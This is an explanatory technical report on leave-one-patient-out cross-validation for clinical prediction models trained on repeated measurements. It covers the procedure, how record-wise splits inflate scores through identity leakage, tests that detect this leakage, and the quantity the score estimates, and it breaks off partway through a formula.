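# Leave-one-patient-out cross-validation for clinical models trained on repeated measurements: what it estimates and where it can overstate performance

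## How leave-one-patient-out validation works and why small studies use it

Leave-one-patient-out cross-validation (LOPO) tests a clinical prediction model on patients whose data were not used to build it. The analyst sets one patient aside, builds the model from the other patients' data, and compares its predictions with the actual outcomes for the patient set aside, then repeats this for every other patient. The method is sometimes called leave-one-subject-out or leave-one-participant-out. It is common in studies that have few patients and many measurements on each, such as those using wearable sensors, bedside monitors or repeated scans.

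A clinical prediction model is a rule, usually one that a computer has fitted to data, that takes a patient's measurements and returns a prediction, such as a diagnosis or the probability of a complication. The data used for fitting are the training set. Performance on the training set is a poor guide to performance on new data, because a flexible model can fit chance variation as well as the real pattern. The analyst therefore sets aside other data with known outcomes, the test set, and uses them to evaluate the model.

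The simplest way to split the data is once at random, for example 80% for training and 20% for testing. In k-fold cross-validation, the usual form of cross-validation, the analyst instead divides the data into k parts (often 5 or 10), trains the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats until every part has served as the test set. Each round of training and testing is called a fold. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, argue that cross-validation suits health care particularly well because it uses all of the data for evaluation, and health datasets are often small, expensive to collect or restricted by privacy rules.

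For example, a hospital study might follow 20 patients for 30 days each. Every day the staff note each patient's vital signs, blood results and current treatment, and a model uses these measurements to predict whether the doctors will change the treatment the next day. A record consists of one patient's measurements at one time and the outcome the model has to predict, so the study has 30 records per patient and 600 in all.

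### The procedure step by step

Let $n$ be the number of patients and $m_i$ the number of records from patient $i$. Record $j$ of patient $i$ consists of the measurements $x_{ij}$ and the outcome $y_{ij}$. The hospital study has $n = 20$ patients with $m_i = 30$ records each. LOPO then runs as follows.

1. Remove all $m_i$ records of patient $i$ from the data.
2. Run the whole model-building procedure on the records of the other $n-1$ patients. Call the resulting model $\hat f_{-i}$, where the subscript marks the patient missing from its training data.
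3. Apply $\hat f_{-i}$ to each $x_{ij}$, which gives $m_i$ predictions for patient $i$.
4. Compare each prediction with the true outcome $y_{ij}$ by means of a loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was (for a yes-or-no prediction, 0 if right and 1 if wrong). Average the loss over the patient's records:

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} L\big(y_{ij}, \hat f_{-i}(x_{ij})\big)$$

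5. Put patient $i$ back and repeat steps 1 to 4 for the next patient, until each of the $n$ patients has been the held-out one exactly once.
6. Combine the results, for instance as the mean $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i$.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes a second version of the last step, which averages over all records together instead of patient by patient. If every patient has 30 records, the two versions give the same result.

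The "whole model-building procedure" in step 2 includes data preparation as well as the final fit. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Per-Fraction Prediction of Normal Tissue Toxicity*, Sud, Huang and colleagues (2026) used LOPO to test a model that predicted which organs would show signs of radiation damage. They studied eight patients with lung cancer who each had three to five sessions of radiotherapy. The 99 observations, one per organ per session, formed 24 sequences, one each for the heart, esophagus and spinal cord of every patient. In each of the eight folds, the team used only the seven training patients' data to calculate the values for filling gaps and the means and standard deviations for putting the measurements on a common scale. They then applied those numbers unchanged to the eighth patient's data.

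In the hospital study, the procedure produces 20 fitted models, and the hospital would normally use none of them. After testing, the analyst fits one more model to the data from all 20 patients for use on the ward.

### Similar names, different splits

LOPO is easy to confuse with ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out a single record, and it is also a close relative of patient-wise k-fold, which holds out several whole patients at a time. Applied to the 600 hospital records, the three schemes look like this:

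| Scheme | Held out in each fold | Folds | Training records | Tested patient's other records in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOPO | 1 patient (30 records) | 20 | 570 | 0 |
| Patient-wise 5-fold | 4 patients (120 records) | 5 | 480 | 0 |
| Ordinary leave-one-out | 1 record | 600 | 599 | 29 |

Leave-one-patient-out (LOPO) validation is patient-wise k-fold cross-validation with k equal to the number of patients. Baygin and colleagues point out that it is the same as ordinary leave-one-out only when each patient contributes a single record. When patients contribute more, ordinary leave-one-out keeps the tested patient's records from other days in the training set, and the model can score well by recognising the patient, a fault known as identity leakage.

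Readers have to check which unit a study held out, because the label in a paper may not show whether it was a sample or a patient. In *Tree-Based Classification of COVID-19 Using NanoString Whole-Blood Immune-Response Profiles*, Yilmaz, Kucukakcali and Akbulut (2026) ran leave-one-out on 32 blood profiles from 13 people, with 22 of the profiles coming from just three patients with COVID-19. They held out one profile at a time, so when they tested on one of the nine profiles from their first patient, the other eight stayed in the training set. They state that this was not participant-level validation. LOPO on the same data would have had 13 folds instead of 32. *Smartphone sensor-based depression detection in campus environments* describes the same kind of split, holding out one of 132 samples at a time although the samples came from only 12 people. However, a knee replacement study discussed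 below uses "LOO-CV" for a true leave-one-patient-out design.

### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy, one of two scores that recur in this literature, is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. If the model gets 24 of a held-out patient's 30 days right, its accuracy on that patient is 80%.

Whether 80% is good depends on how often the most common outcome occurs. *Predictive models for health-related quality of life built on two telemonitoring datasets* (Tashkovska, Krsteski and colleagues, 2024) uses data much like those in the hospital example. Its 1,086 daily records from 24 patients with heart failure each pair sensor measurements with the patient's own report of feeling better, the same or worse. The model's accuracy was 69% when tested by leaving out one patient at a time, but always predicting "the same" would give 73%, because that answer made up 73%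 of the reports.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence. Many models return a score, which someone then turns into a yes or no by choosing a cut-off. AUC needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose the doctors changed one patient's treatment after 6 of the 30 days. There are 6 × 24 = 144 ways to pair a day followed by a change with a day that wasn't. If the model gives the higher score to the day followed by a change in 108 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.75.

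AUC does not show how the share of positive predictions that are correct changes with prevalence. In a worked example by Baygin and colleagues, a model has an AUC of 0.934 both in a group where half the cases are positive and in one where 5% are. At the same cut-off, 94% of its positive predictions are correct in the first group and 47% in the second.

### Why small studies choose it

Studies with repeated measurements are often very small. *The Usefulness of Wearable Sensors for Detecting Freezing of Gait*, a systematic review of 43 studies of a walking problem in Parkinson's disease, found a median of 17 patients per study. At that size, a single test on a fifth of the patients would include only three or four people. *Perforator-Aware Explainable Microsurgical Intelligence for Basilar Trunk Aneurysm Reconstruction* explains that its 31 patients were too few for an 80/20 split, so each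 model was trained on 30 patients and tested on the one left out.

Training on $n-1$ patients also keeps the tested models close to the final one. A model trained on fewer patients usually predicts less well, so a scheme that trains on half the patients tends to underestimate the final model's performance. *Machine Learning Classification to Identify the Stage of Brain-Computer Interface Therapy* cites LOPO's lower bias as a reason to use it in a study of 20 participants, each with one brain recording from before therapy and one from after, and it holds out both of a participant's recordings together. The gain over other patient-wise schemes is modest, though, since with 20 patients LOPO trains on 19, ten-fold cross-validation on 18 and five-fold on 16.

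A stronger reason to use LOPO, at least for anyone who wants to reproduce the result, is that there is only one way to leave out each patient once. By contrast, there are about 2.5 billion ways to divide 20 patients into five groups of four, and in a small study the score can shift noticeably from one division to another. *Risk Assessment of Sarcopenia in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* counts it as an advantage that leave-one-out returns the same result on every run. The split is always the same, but the score is the same only if the fitting is also deterministic. One of the two methods in that study, the random forest, draws random samples of its training data, so its results can still vary unless the analyst fixes the random seed.

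Each fold tests one patient, so the analyst gets a separate result for every patient. In an artificial dataset that Baygin and colleagues constructed, with 20 recordings from each of 30 subjects, the average accuracy is 71%, but individual accuracies range from 50% to 95%. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026), which re-examines models of how warm or cool people like their rooms, shows why separate results matter. In earlier work, a few people whose answers were trivially easy to predict accounted for much of the reported improvement. That work averaged over 100 or more random splits, which hid these people by mixing them with other participants each time. Patient-wise k-fold also holds out each patient once, so it can give per-patient results too, but only if the analyst breaks the results down by patient.

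LOPO requires fitting the model $n$ times, and whether that is practical depends on the model. Collins, Maktabi and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Recognition of Colon and Esophagogastric Cancer with Machine Learning*, trained models to find cancer in hyperspectral images, which record about a hundred wavelengths of light at each point of the tissue. They had one image from each of 12 patients with colon cancer and 10 with cancer of the esophagus or stomach, and each record was a small patch of an image. They call LOPO standard practice for medical datasets of limited size. Their neural network took about 7 hours per fold on the colon images, or 84 hours for all 12. It took about 15 hours per fold on the two groups combined, or nearly two weeks if the 22 folds run one after another. The best AUC was 0.93. Two of the colon patients had no cancerous tissue in their images, so an AUC could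 not be calculated for them individually without positive patches to rank.

Computing time becomes a problem as the number of patients grows. *Impact of Pre- and Post-Processing Steps for Supervised Classification of Colorectal Cancer*, also on hyperspectral images, had 56 patients, so each network design had to be trained 56 times. Because this was too slow, the team left out four patients at a time for some experiments, which reduced the number of trainings to 14 and made the method patient-wise k-fold cross-validation.

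Leave-one-patient-out validation (LOPO) can be run on hundreds of patients when the model is simple. *Predicting total knee arthroplasty from ultrasonography using machine learning* (Tiulpin, Saarakkala and colleagues, 2022) used it on 557 people and their 1,114 knees to predict who would need a knee replacement in the next five to seven years. Each fold held out a person rather than a single knee because each person contributed two. Every fold also contained a second patient-wise loop for choosing the model's settings (nested cross-validation), but this was practical because the model was a logistic regression, which fits quickly, and the folds ran in parallel. AUC rose from 0.69 with clinical information alone to 0.79 with ultrasound added. The study is larger than the others, but only 30 knees went on to surgery, so a test set made from a random fifth of the data would have included only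 about six of them.

Opinions differ on how strongly to prefer leave-one-out. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* reports a general consensus in favour of it wherever computing time allows. Baygin and colleagues hold that no validation method is best everywhere, and for studies with hundreds of subjects they often prefer patient-wise k-fold because it takes less computing time. With 20 patients and a model that fits in seconds, computing time is not a reason to avoid leave-one-patient-out.

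LOPO appeals to clinicians because it resembles practice. *Cross-Validation Approaches for Replicability in Psychology* makes this point about diagnosis, where a model is applied to someone whose data it was not trained on. In *Heart Rate Variability Integrated into a Longitudinal Multimodal Model*, Schütz, Boss and colleagues (2026) imitated practice more closely. They studied 101 intensive-care patients who had had a brain haemorrhage, about a third of whom later developed an insufficient blood supply to the brain. For each patient, they trained a model on 48-hour stretches of data from the other 100, then used it to estimate the held-out patient's risk every hour of the stay, up to day 14, much as it would be used at the bedside. LOPO itself, however, splits the data by person and not by time.

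## What goes wrong when one patient's records are split between training and test

A record-wise split assigns records to the training and test sets at random, regardless of which patient they came from. In the hospital study of 20 patients, a random 80/20 split would put about 24 of each patient's 30 records in the training set and about 6 in the test set, so the test set would contain no new patients. The model can then score well by recognising patients, even if it has found no sign of the condition. Ordinary leave-one-out allows the same identity leakage.

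### An example with four people

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) explain the fault with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person's speed is constant.

Suppose the model learns a cut-off speed below which it predicts Parkinson's, and the analyst holds out one person at a time. Without the slow healthy person, whose speed is 0.4, the cut-off falls between 0.6 and 1.0, so the model wrongly classifies that person as having Parkinson's. Without the faster of the two patients, whose speed is 0.6, the cut-off falls between 0.2 and 0.4, so the model wrongly classifies that patient as healthy. The model classifies only the fastest and slowest people correctly, so accuracy is roughly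 50%, the same as guessing.

Now suppose each person contributes ten records, and we hold out one record at a time. When the held-out record comes from the slow healthy person, the training set contains nine others with the same speed, all labelled healthy. Nobody with Parkinson's walks at 0.4, so any model flexible enough to treat each speed separately will classify it correctly. The same is true for the other three people, so accuracy is 100%.

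A model that copies the label of the most similar training record also scores 100% on the record-wise test. But it gets all four people wrong when the analyst holds out whole people, because each person's nearest neighbour in speed belongs to the other group.

### Which kind of variation opens the gap

Real measurements vary from day to day as well as from person to person. To find out which kind of variation matters, Saeb and colleagues simulated data from a simple model. In the notation used for LOPO above, measurement $k$ in record $j$ of person $i$ is

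$$x_{ijk} = a\,\beta_i + b\,u_{ik} + c\,v_{ijk} + d\,\varepsilon_k$$

The terms have these meanings:

- $a\beta_i$ is the disease effect, where $\beta_i$ is 1 for people with the disease and −1 for healthy people.
- $b\,u_{ik}$ is between-patient variation. The simulation draws $u_{ik}$ once for each person and measurement, so it is the same in all of that person's records and works like a fingerprint.
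- $c\,v_{ijk}$ is within-patient variation, drawn afresh for every record.
- $d\,\varepsilon_k$ shifts a measurement by the same amount for everyone, so it cannot help to tell people apart.

All random draws come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Saeb and colleagues used ten measurements per record and set $a$ to 0.5. If $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.5, the average squared distance between two records is as follows.

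| The two records come from | Formula | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | $10 \times 2c^2$ | 5 |
| Two people with the same diagnosis | $10 \times 2(b^2 + c^2)$ | 25 |
| Two people with different diagnoses | $10 \times [2(b^2 + c^2) + (2a)^2]$ | 35 |

The squared distance between two records is 20 larger if they come from different people, and only 10 more if those people also have different diagnoses. If the training set holds many records from the test patient, the closest match to a test record is almost always another of that patient's records, which has the right label.

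In the simulation, Saeb and colleagues varied $b$ and $c$ from 0 to 2 and the number of people from 4 to 32, each with 100 records. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on half the data and tested them on the other half. They also measured the true error on ten more simulated people.

Between-patient variation drove the gap. With few people, raising $b$ alone left the record-wise error unchanged, because the training set included records showing nearly everyone's individual characteristics. The patient-wise error rose sharply, because a new person's characteristics hide the disease effect. Raising $c$ increased both errors, but the patient-wise error rose more. The patient-wise estimate stayed close to the true error throughout, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. Adding people narrowed the gap, because 32 people are harder to tell apart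 than 4, but did not close it.

The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that lies between patients. Among people with the same diagnosis in this model, it is $b^2/(b^2+c^2)$, or 0.8 in the example above.

### How large the overstatement is in practice

Saeb and colleagues also compared the two splits on real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while walking, climbing stairs, sitting, standing or lying down. The task was to identify the activity from a 2.56-second record of motion data, and there were 10,299 records. With all 30 people, the error was about 2% under a record-wise split. Under a patient-wise split, it was 9% with two folds and about 7% with 30 folds (LOPO).

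With only two people in the data, the record-wise error was still 2%, while the patient-wise error was 27%. A model's error on new people should fall as it trains on more people. The record-wise error did not change, which suggests that it was not measuring performance on new people. Everyone in this dataset performed all six activities, so knowing who a person was did not reveal the activity, but the model could still benefit from having seen how that person walks or sits.

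Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 had split the data record-wise. Among the 47 papers with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise papers and 13% for patient-wise ones. The papers dealt with different conditions and tasks, so the split may not account for the whole difference. The two groups had nearly the same median number of citations, which suggests that readers were not discounting the record-wise results.

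Hagan (2026) describes a more recent case in *Validation of Clinical Prediction Models with Repeated-Measures Predictors*. Five teams competed to predict deaths from daily vital signs recorded during about 6,000 admissions to neonatal intensive care. Only one team accounted for the repeated records, by using LOPO. Its logistic regression had the highest AUC on the held-out test data, ahead of a neural network and several tree-based models. Five entries are too few to show that LOPO was the reason.

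Comparisons on a single dataset are more informative because only the split changes. Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, studied 72 people who had had surgery to rebuild a knee ligament. Each performed between 5 and 10 sideways hops in a motion-capture laboratory, 623 in all. The models predicted from a single hop whether the person feared another injury. The label came from a questionnaire, so it was the same for all of a person's hops. Half of the people were in each group. The table shows the accuracy of six of the ten models, all with fixed settings.

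| Model | Record-wise 10-fold | LOPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

The other four models had gaps of 0.11 to 0.17. Karbalaie and colleagues write that the two linear models at the bottom of the table changed by 0.03 or less, but their figures show changes of 0.06 and 0.07.

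The models best able to memorise individuals have the largest gaps. Extra trees, XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees, which can mark off a small region around one person's hops. The k-nearest-neighbours method looks up the most similar training records. A linear model divides all the hops with a single straight boundary.

Identity leakage can lead an analyst to choose the wrong model. On the record-wise scores, extra trees beat logistic regression by 21 percentage points, which would seem to justify the more complex model. Under leave-one-patient-out cross-validation, the difference was 2 points.

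However, splitting a person's records between training and test can also inflate the measured performance of linear models. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used a penalised logistic regression to detect Parkinson's disease from 195 voice recordings of 32 people. They kept the model, class weights and number of folds the same, and changed only whether each person's recordings stayed in the same fold. AUC was 0.892 with record-wise folds and 0.693 with patient-wise folds. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.087 to 0.330.

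A linear model may have leaked so much more here than in the hop study because there were more measurements relative to the number of people. Each voice recording had 22 measurements, enough for a straight boundary to divide 32 points into two groups in almost any way. The hop study had 10 measurements and 72 people, so a straight boundary could produce only a tiny fraction of the possible divisions.

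Datta and Miranda Soberanis found the same problem when the outcome was a number. They predicted a symptom score for 42 people with Parkinson's from about 140 home voice recordings each. They measured performance with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse. $R^2$ was 0.105 with record-wise folds and −0.037 with patient-wise folds. The recordings were of no measurable use for a new patient, even though the record-wise result looks like a weak but real signal.

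### What makes it worse

Hagan (2026), in *Quantifying the Optimism of Naive Cross-Validation for Binary Outcome Prediction*, measured the size of the error in a simulation with 162 combinations of conditions and up to 500 datasets for each. The simulation varied the number of patients from 20 to 150, the intraclass correlation from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of patients with the outcome from 10% to 35%, and the autocorrelation (how closely a patient's successive records resemble one another) from 0.2 to 0.8. Each patient had one fixed outcome, and the model was again a penalised logistic regression.

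Record-wise 10-fold cross-validation overstated AUC in every condition, by 0.039 to 0.204. The overstatement grew steadily with higher intraclass correlation, higher autocorrelation, fewer patients and rarer outcomes. Higher intraclass correlation makes each patient easier to recognise from their records. Higher autocorrelation makes records from neighbouring days near-copies of each other, and a random split usually leaves the days just before and after a test record in the training set.

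These conditions are typical of the small studies that use LOPO. Hagan's real example used daily oxygen measurements from 101 infants with extremely low birth weight. Of these, 48 developed an eye disease of premature babies, including 15 with the severe form. The record-wise split overstated AUC by 0.031 for any form of the disease and by 0.078 for the severe form.

Patient-wise 10-fold cross-validation differed from leaving out one patient at a time by 0.002 on average in the simulation and by at most 0.015 in the infant data. This suggests that keeping each patient's records together matters far more than holding out exactly one patient per fold. Because both schemes are patient-wise, their agreement is not evidence that either is correct.

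Including more patients reduces identity leakage, but the leakage can still be large in a fairly large study. Carlson, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2025), in *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist*, describe earlier work on detecting autism from the brain's electrical activity in 293 people. The AUC was 0.72 with a patient-wise split and above 0.9 with a record-wise split and a flexible deep-learning model.

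The problem can occur even with few records per person. Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi (2021), in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques*, used just two phone recordings from each person, 4,926 records in all, to detect Parkinson's disease. One of their models had an accuracy of 73.75% when they left out one record at a time and 62.68% when they left out one person at a time. They had also set aside a third of the data, from other people, as a final check. The patient-wise estimate was closer to the result on those people for both of their models, but it was still off by about 10 percentage points for the first, compared with about 20 for the record-wise estimate. For the other model, a random forest, the patient-wise estimate was off by about 3 points and the record-wise estimate by more than 25.

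### How to detect it

An analyst with access to the data can compare the two splits directly, as in the studies above. A lower patient-wise score does not by itself prove that the model was recognising people, though. Some researchers have defended record-wise splits on the ground that patient-wise training can leave a model underfitted when patients differ widely. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a permutation test that measures recognition separately. It works as follows:

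1. Split the records at random into a training set and a test set, ignoring who they came from.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, so that each person gets an arbitrary label that is the same on all of that person's records.
3. Train the model on the shuffled labels, test it on the shuffled labels, and note the AUC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (Chaibub Neto and colleagues did so 1,000 times).

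Shuffling the labels between people removes any link between the measurements and the disease, so a model that cannot recognise people should have an AUC of about 0.5. A model that can recognise them can still score higher, because each person has the same label in the training and test sets. The further the AUCs with shuffled labels lie above 0.5, the more identity leakage the split allows.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to data from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. For voice recordings from 22 participants, the shuffled scores centred on an AUC of 0.95. The score with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, so the model had learned to recognise the speakers but little or nothing about the disease. For finger-tapping data, also from 22 participants, the true score was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, so that model had learned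 some sign of the disease as well as identity.

The shuffled scores were closer to 0.5 in larger groups (240 people for voice and 290 for tapping). Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling more people apart. The larger groups also included people with as few as 10 records, while everyone in the small groups had at least 100, so the model had less data from which to learn each person's characteristics.

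This form of the test requires one fixed label per person, so it would work for a diagnosis but not for the hospital study, where the outcome changes from day to day. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, also shuffles labels, but to check whether a score from a patient-wise split could be due to chance.

Carlson and colleagues use two similar checks. They train the model to identify which individual a record came from, and they give each individual a random label and test whether the model can predict it. They ran both checks on brain recordings from 26 mice, cut into 58,135 one-second records. Under a record-wise split, a small neural network identified the right mouse 95% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. They then trained the same kind of network to predict the mouse's genotype (normal or carrying a mutation used to model bipolar disorder), whether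 the mouse was under stress at that moment, and a random label.

| Outcome | AUC, record-wise | AUC, whole mice held out |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each mouse | 0.979 | 0.579 |
| Genotype | 0.980 | 0.639 |
| Stress | 0.932 | 0.886 |

The record-wise AUC for genotype is almost perfect but no better than the AUC for a random label, so it is not evidence that the recordings reveal genotype. With whole mice held out, the AUC for the random label varied widely between folds and was compatible with 0.5.

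The gap was much smaller for stress. Every mouse had both calm and stressful periods, so recognising the mouse did not reveal whether it was stressed. The hospital study resembles this case because each patient has some days that are followed by a change of treatment and some that are not. It would resemble the genotype case if treatment changed nearly every day for some patients and hardly ever for others, because a patient's identity would then predict the outcome well.

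Holding out whole sessions or days instead of whole people does not solve the problem. Carlson and colleagues gave each of 16 people one of five random labels and tried to predict it from brain recordings made in three sessions. The network was right 93.7% of the time when they held out one session at a time, but only 20.9% of the time when they held out whole people, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

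Readers of a published paper usually cannot run these tests, but they can apply some of the rules that Saeb and colleagues used to sort papers in their review from the text alone. They counted a study as record-wise if it had more folds than people, or if it described a random split of the whole dataset. The COVID-19 study described earlier, with 32 folds for 13 people, meets the first condition.

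### What leave-one-patient-out validation fixes

LOPO prevents identity leakage because the training data contain no sample of the test patient's fingerprint $u_{ik}$. The fingerprint then acts as noise that makes prediction harder, as it would for a new patient.

LOPO keeps a test patient's records out of the training set only if patient identifiers are correct. If someone is admitted twice and receives a new number the second time, LOPO treats the two admissions as different patients and trains on one while testing on the other. The analyst has to merge such duplicates before forming the folds.

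## What the score estimates: performance on a new patient from the same source

LOPO removes identity leakage by holding out whole patients. Its score estimates the average error on a new patient from the population that supplied the study's patients, for models built by the same procedure from $n-1$ patients. Statisticians call this average error the estimand, and this report calls it the target quantity.

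### The target quantity as a formula

Let $D_{n-1}$ be a training set of $n-1$ patients drawn at random from a population, and let $\hat f_{D_{n-1}}$ be the model that the procedure builds from it. Now draw one more patient from the same population, with records $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)$. With the loss $L$ defined earlier, the target quantity is

$$\theta_{n-1} = \mathbb{E}_{D_{n-1}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new patient}}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(y_j, \hat f_{D_{n-1}}(x_j)\big)\right]$$

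The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over possible outcomes. The inner average is over all the new patients that one fixed model might be applied to. The outer average is over all the groups of $n-1$ patients that the study might have recruited, each of which would have produced a different model.

LOPO follows this formula, with the held-out patient $i$ as the new patient. If all $n$ patients are independent draws from the population, the average loss $\ell_i$ on patient $i$ has expected value $\theta_{n-1}$, and so does the mean of all $n$ losses. The losses are correlated because any two training sets share $n-2$ patients. This correlation affects how much the score varies from study to study, but not its expected value.

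In the hospital study of 20 patients, $\theta_{19}$ is the share of days on which a model trained on data from 19 patients would wrongly predict whether the doctors will change a new patient's treatment the next day.

### The score describes the procedure, not the final model

The error rate of the hospital's model on future patients depends on which 20 people the study happened to recruit. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the particular model being used.

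The proof rests on a standard fact about ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a linear regression. If the noise in the outcomes is normal with constant variance, then, given the measurements, the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals, the gaps between the observed outcomes and the fitted values. The model's true error depends on the coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so the estimate contains no information about whether this particular fit is better or worse than usual.

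Bates and colleagues restate the result with two datasets that have identical measurements but separately drawn outcomes. Cross-validation on the second dataset estimates the error of the model fitted to the first as well as cross-validation on the first does.

The theorem covers both leave-one-out and k-fold cross-validation, but it assumes independent records and a least-squares model, so it doesn't automatically apply to a random forest trained on repeated measurements. The distinction also becomes small when a study has far more records than measurements per record, because every training set then gives nearly the same model. It matters mainly in small clinical studies with many measurements per record.

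Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, accept that practitioners usually care about one particular model, but expect its error to be similar to the average across models trained on different samples. That is reasonable as a first guess. How far a particular model's error can be from that average depends on how much models from different studies would differ. The folds of a LOPO analysis provide little information about this, because their training sets overlap so heavily that the fitted models will be much more alike than models from two separate studies.

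It is possible to aim at a particular model. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, split the data once, train the model they intend to release on one part and test it on the other. They then repeat the exercise with many other random splits and combine the results:

$$\widehat{\text{Err}} = \frac{\hat\sigma_0^{-2}\,\widehat{\text{Err}}_0 + \hat\tau_0^{-2}\,\hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0^{-2} + \hat\tau_0^{-2}}$$

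Here $\widehat{\text{Err}}_0$ is the released model's error on its test set, and $\hat\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of that estimate. The average error over all the splits is $\hat\mu_0$, and $\hat\tau_0^2$ measures how much the true error varies between models from different splits. When $\hat\tau_0^2$ is small, the formula gives a value close to the ordinary cross-validation average. When the test set is large, the formula gives more weight to the released model's test error.

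Pan and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals using 80 training and 220 test records. The combined estimate missed the true error by 1,940 on average, slightly less than the single split (2,050) and cross-validation (2,040). The method also requires releasing a model trained on only part of the data, which is a serious drawback in a study of 20 patients.

### The effect of training on one patient fewer

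LOPO trains each tested model on one fewer patient than the final model uses, so $\theta_{n-1}$ is usually a little higher than $\theta_n$, and LOPO slightly overstates the error.

The size of this bias depends on how fast the model improves as training patients are added. For many simple models, the excess error over the best achievable falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ training patients. If training on 20 patients leaves an excess of 10 percentage points, training on 19 leaves $10 \times 20/19 \approx 10.5$. If training on three patients leaves an excess of 10 points, training on two leaves 15.

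Bates and colleagues find that the bias is negligible compared with the random variation of the score when the number of measurements is fixed and small. They warn that it can be appreciable for methods that pick a few useful measurements out of very many, because these methods may behave quite differently when the sample size changes slightly.

### Independence between patients

The formula describes real use only if the study's patients are independent draws from one population, the model is used on that same population, and none of its future patients contributed to the training data.

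LOPO cross-validation requires patients to be independent of one another, but one patient's records may be correlated in almost any way because they all leave the training set together. Xu and Huang (2012), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Efficient Computation of the Leave-Subject-Out Cross-Validation*, gave a theoretical justification for a common use of the method, choosing how smooth a fitted curve should be. They showed that, with many patients, the LOPO score equals the curve's true squared error plus an amount that is the same for every candidate curve, so minimising the score is as good as minimising the true error. Their proof requires that no patient has an outsized influence on the fit.

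The independence premise fails when patients are related. If the hospital study recruited ten pairs of siblings, then each time the analyst holds out one sibling, the other stays in the training set. The model can then learn something about the held-out patient's family, which it could not do for an unrelated new patient.

Hornung and colleagues simulated data of this kind, with people grouped into clusters such as households, and compared assigning people to folds regardless of cluster with keeping each cluster in one fold. When all the measurements varied within a cluster, disregarding the clusters understated the error only slightly with 10 clusters and not noticeably with 50. When one measurement was the same for everyone in a cluster, as household income would be, the understatement was considerable in many settings. So a few relatives in a study may have little effect on the estimated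 error unless the model uses something the whole family shares, such as an address or a genetic variant, and holding out whole families removes the problem.

### New patients and known patients

Leave-one-patient-out cross-validation assumes that future patients are absent from the training data. That is true for a diagnostic test used on people the clinic has never seen, but not for a model that monitors patients whose earlier measurements were in the training data.

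Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) debated this and related points in three separately signed pieces, published together as *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Little and Varoquaux had reviewed Saeb and colleagues' paper comparing record-wise and patient-wise splits, and Saeb and colleagues wrote the third piece in reply.

Varoquaux writes the outcome as $y = f(X, Z) + e$, where $X$ is the measurements, $e$ is noise and $Z$ is a background variable such as the patient's identity. The expected error can then be one of two averages:

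- If the model will meet new patients, the average has to run over $Z$, that is, over all the people who might come. All of a patient's records must then be on the same side of the split.
- If the model will forecast the course of a patient whose past it has learned from, $Z$ stays fixed. That patient's earlier records belong in the training set and the later ones in the test set.

LOPO estimates the error for new patients. If the hospital instead retrained its model every night on each current patient's own records, the LOPO score would be too pessimistic. A simple model shows by how much. Let the outcome be a number,

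$$y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the population average, $b_i$ is patient $i$'s lasting deviation from it, with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is independent daily variation, with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Assume both are normally distributed and $\mu$ is known. For a new patient, the best prediction is $\mu$, and its expected squared error is $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$. For a patient with $m$ past records in the training set, the model can also estimate $b_i$, which reduces the expected squared error to

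$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + m\,\sigma_b^2}$$

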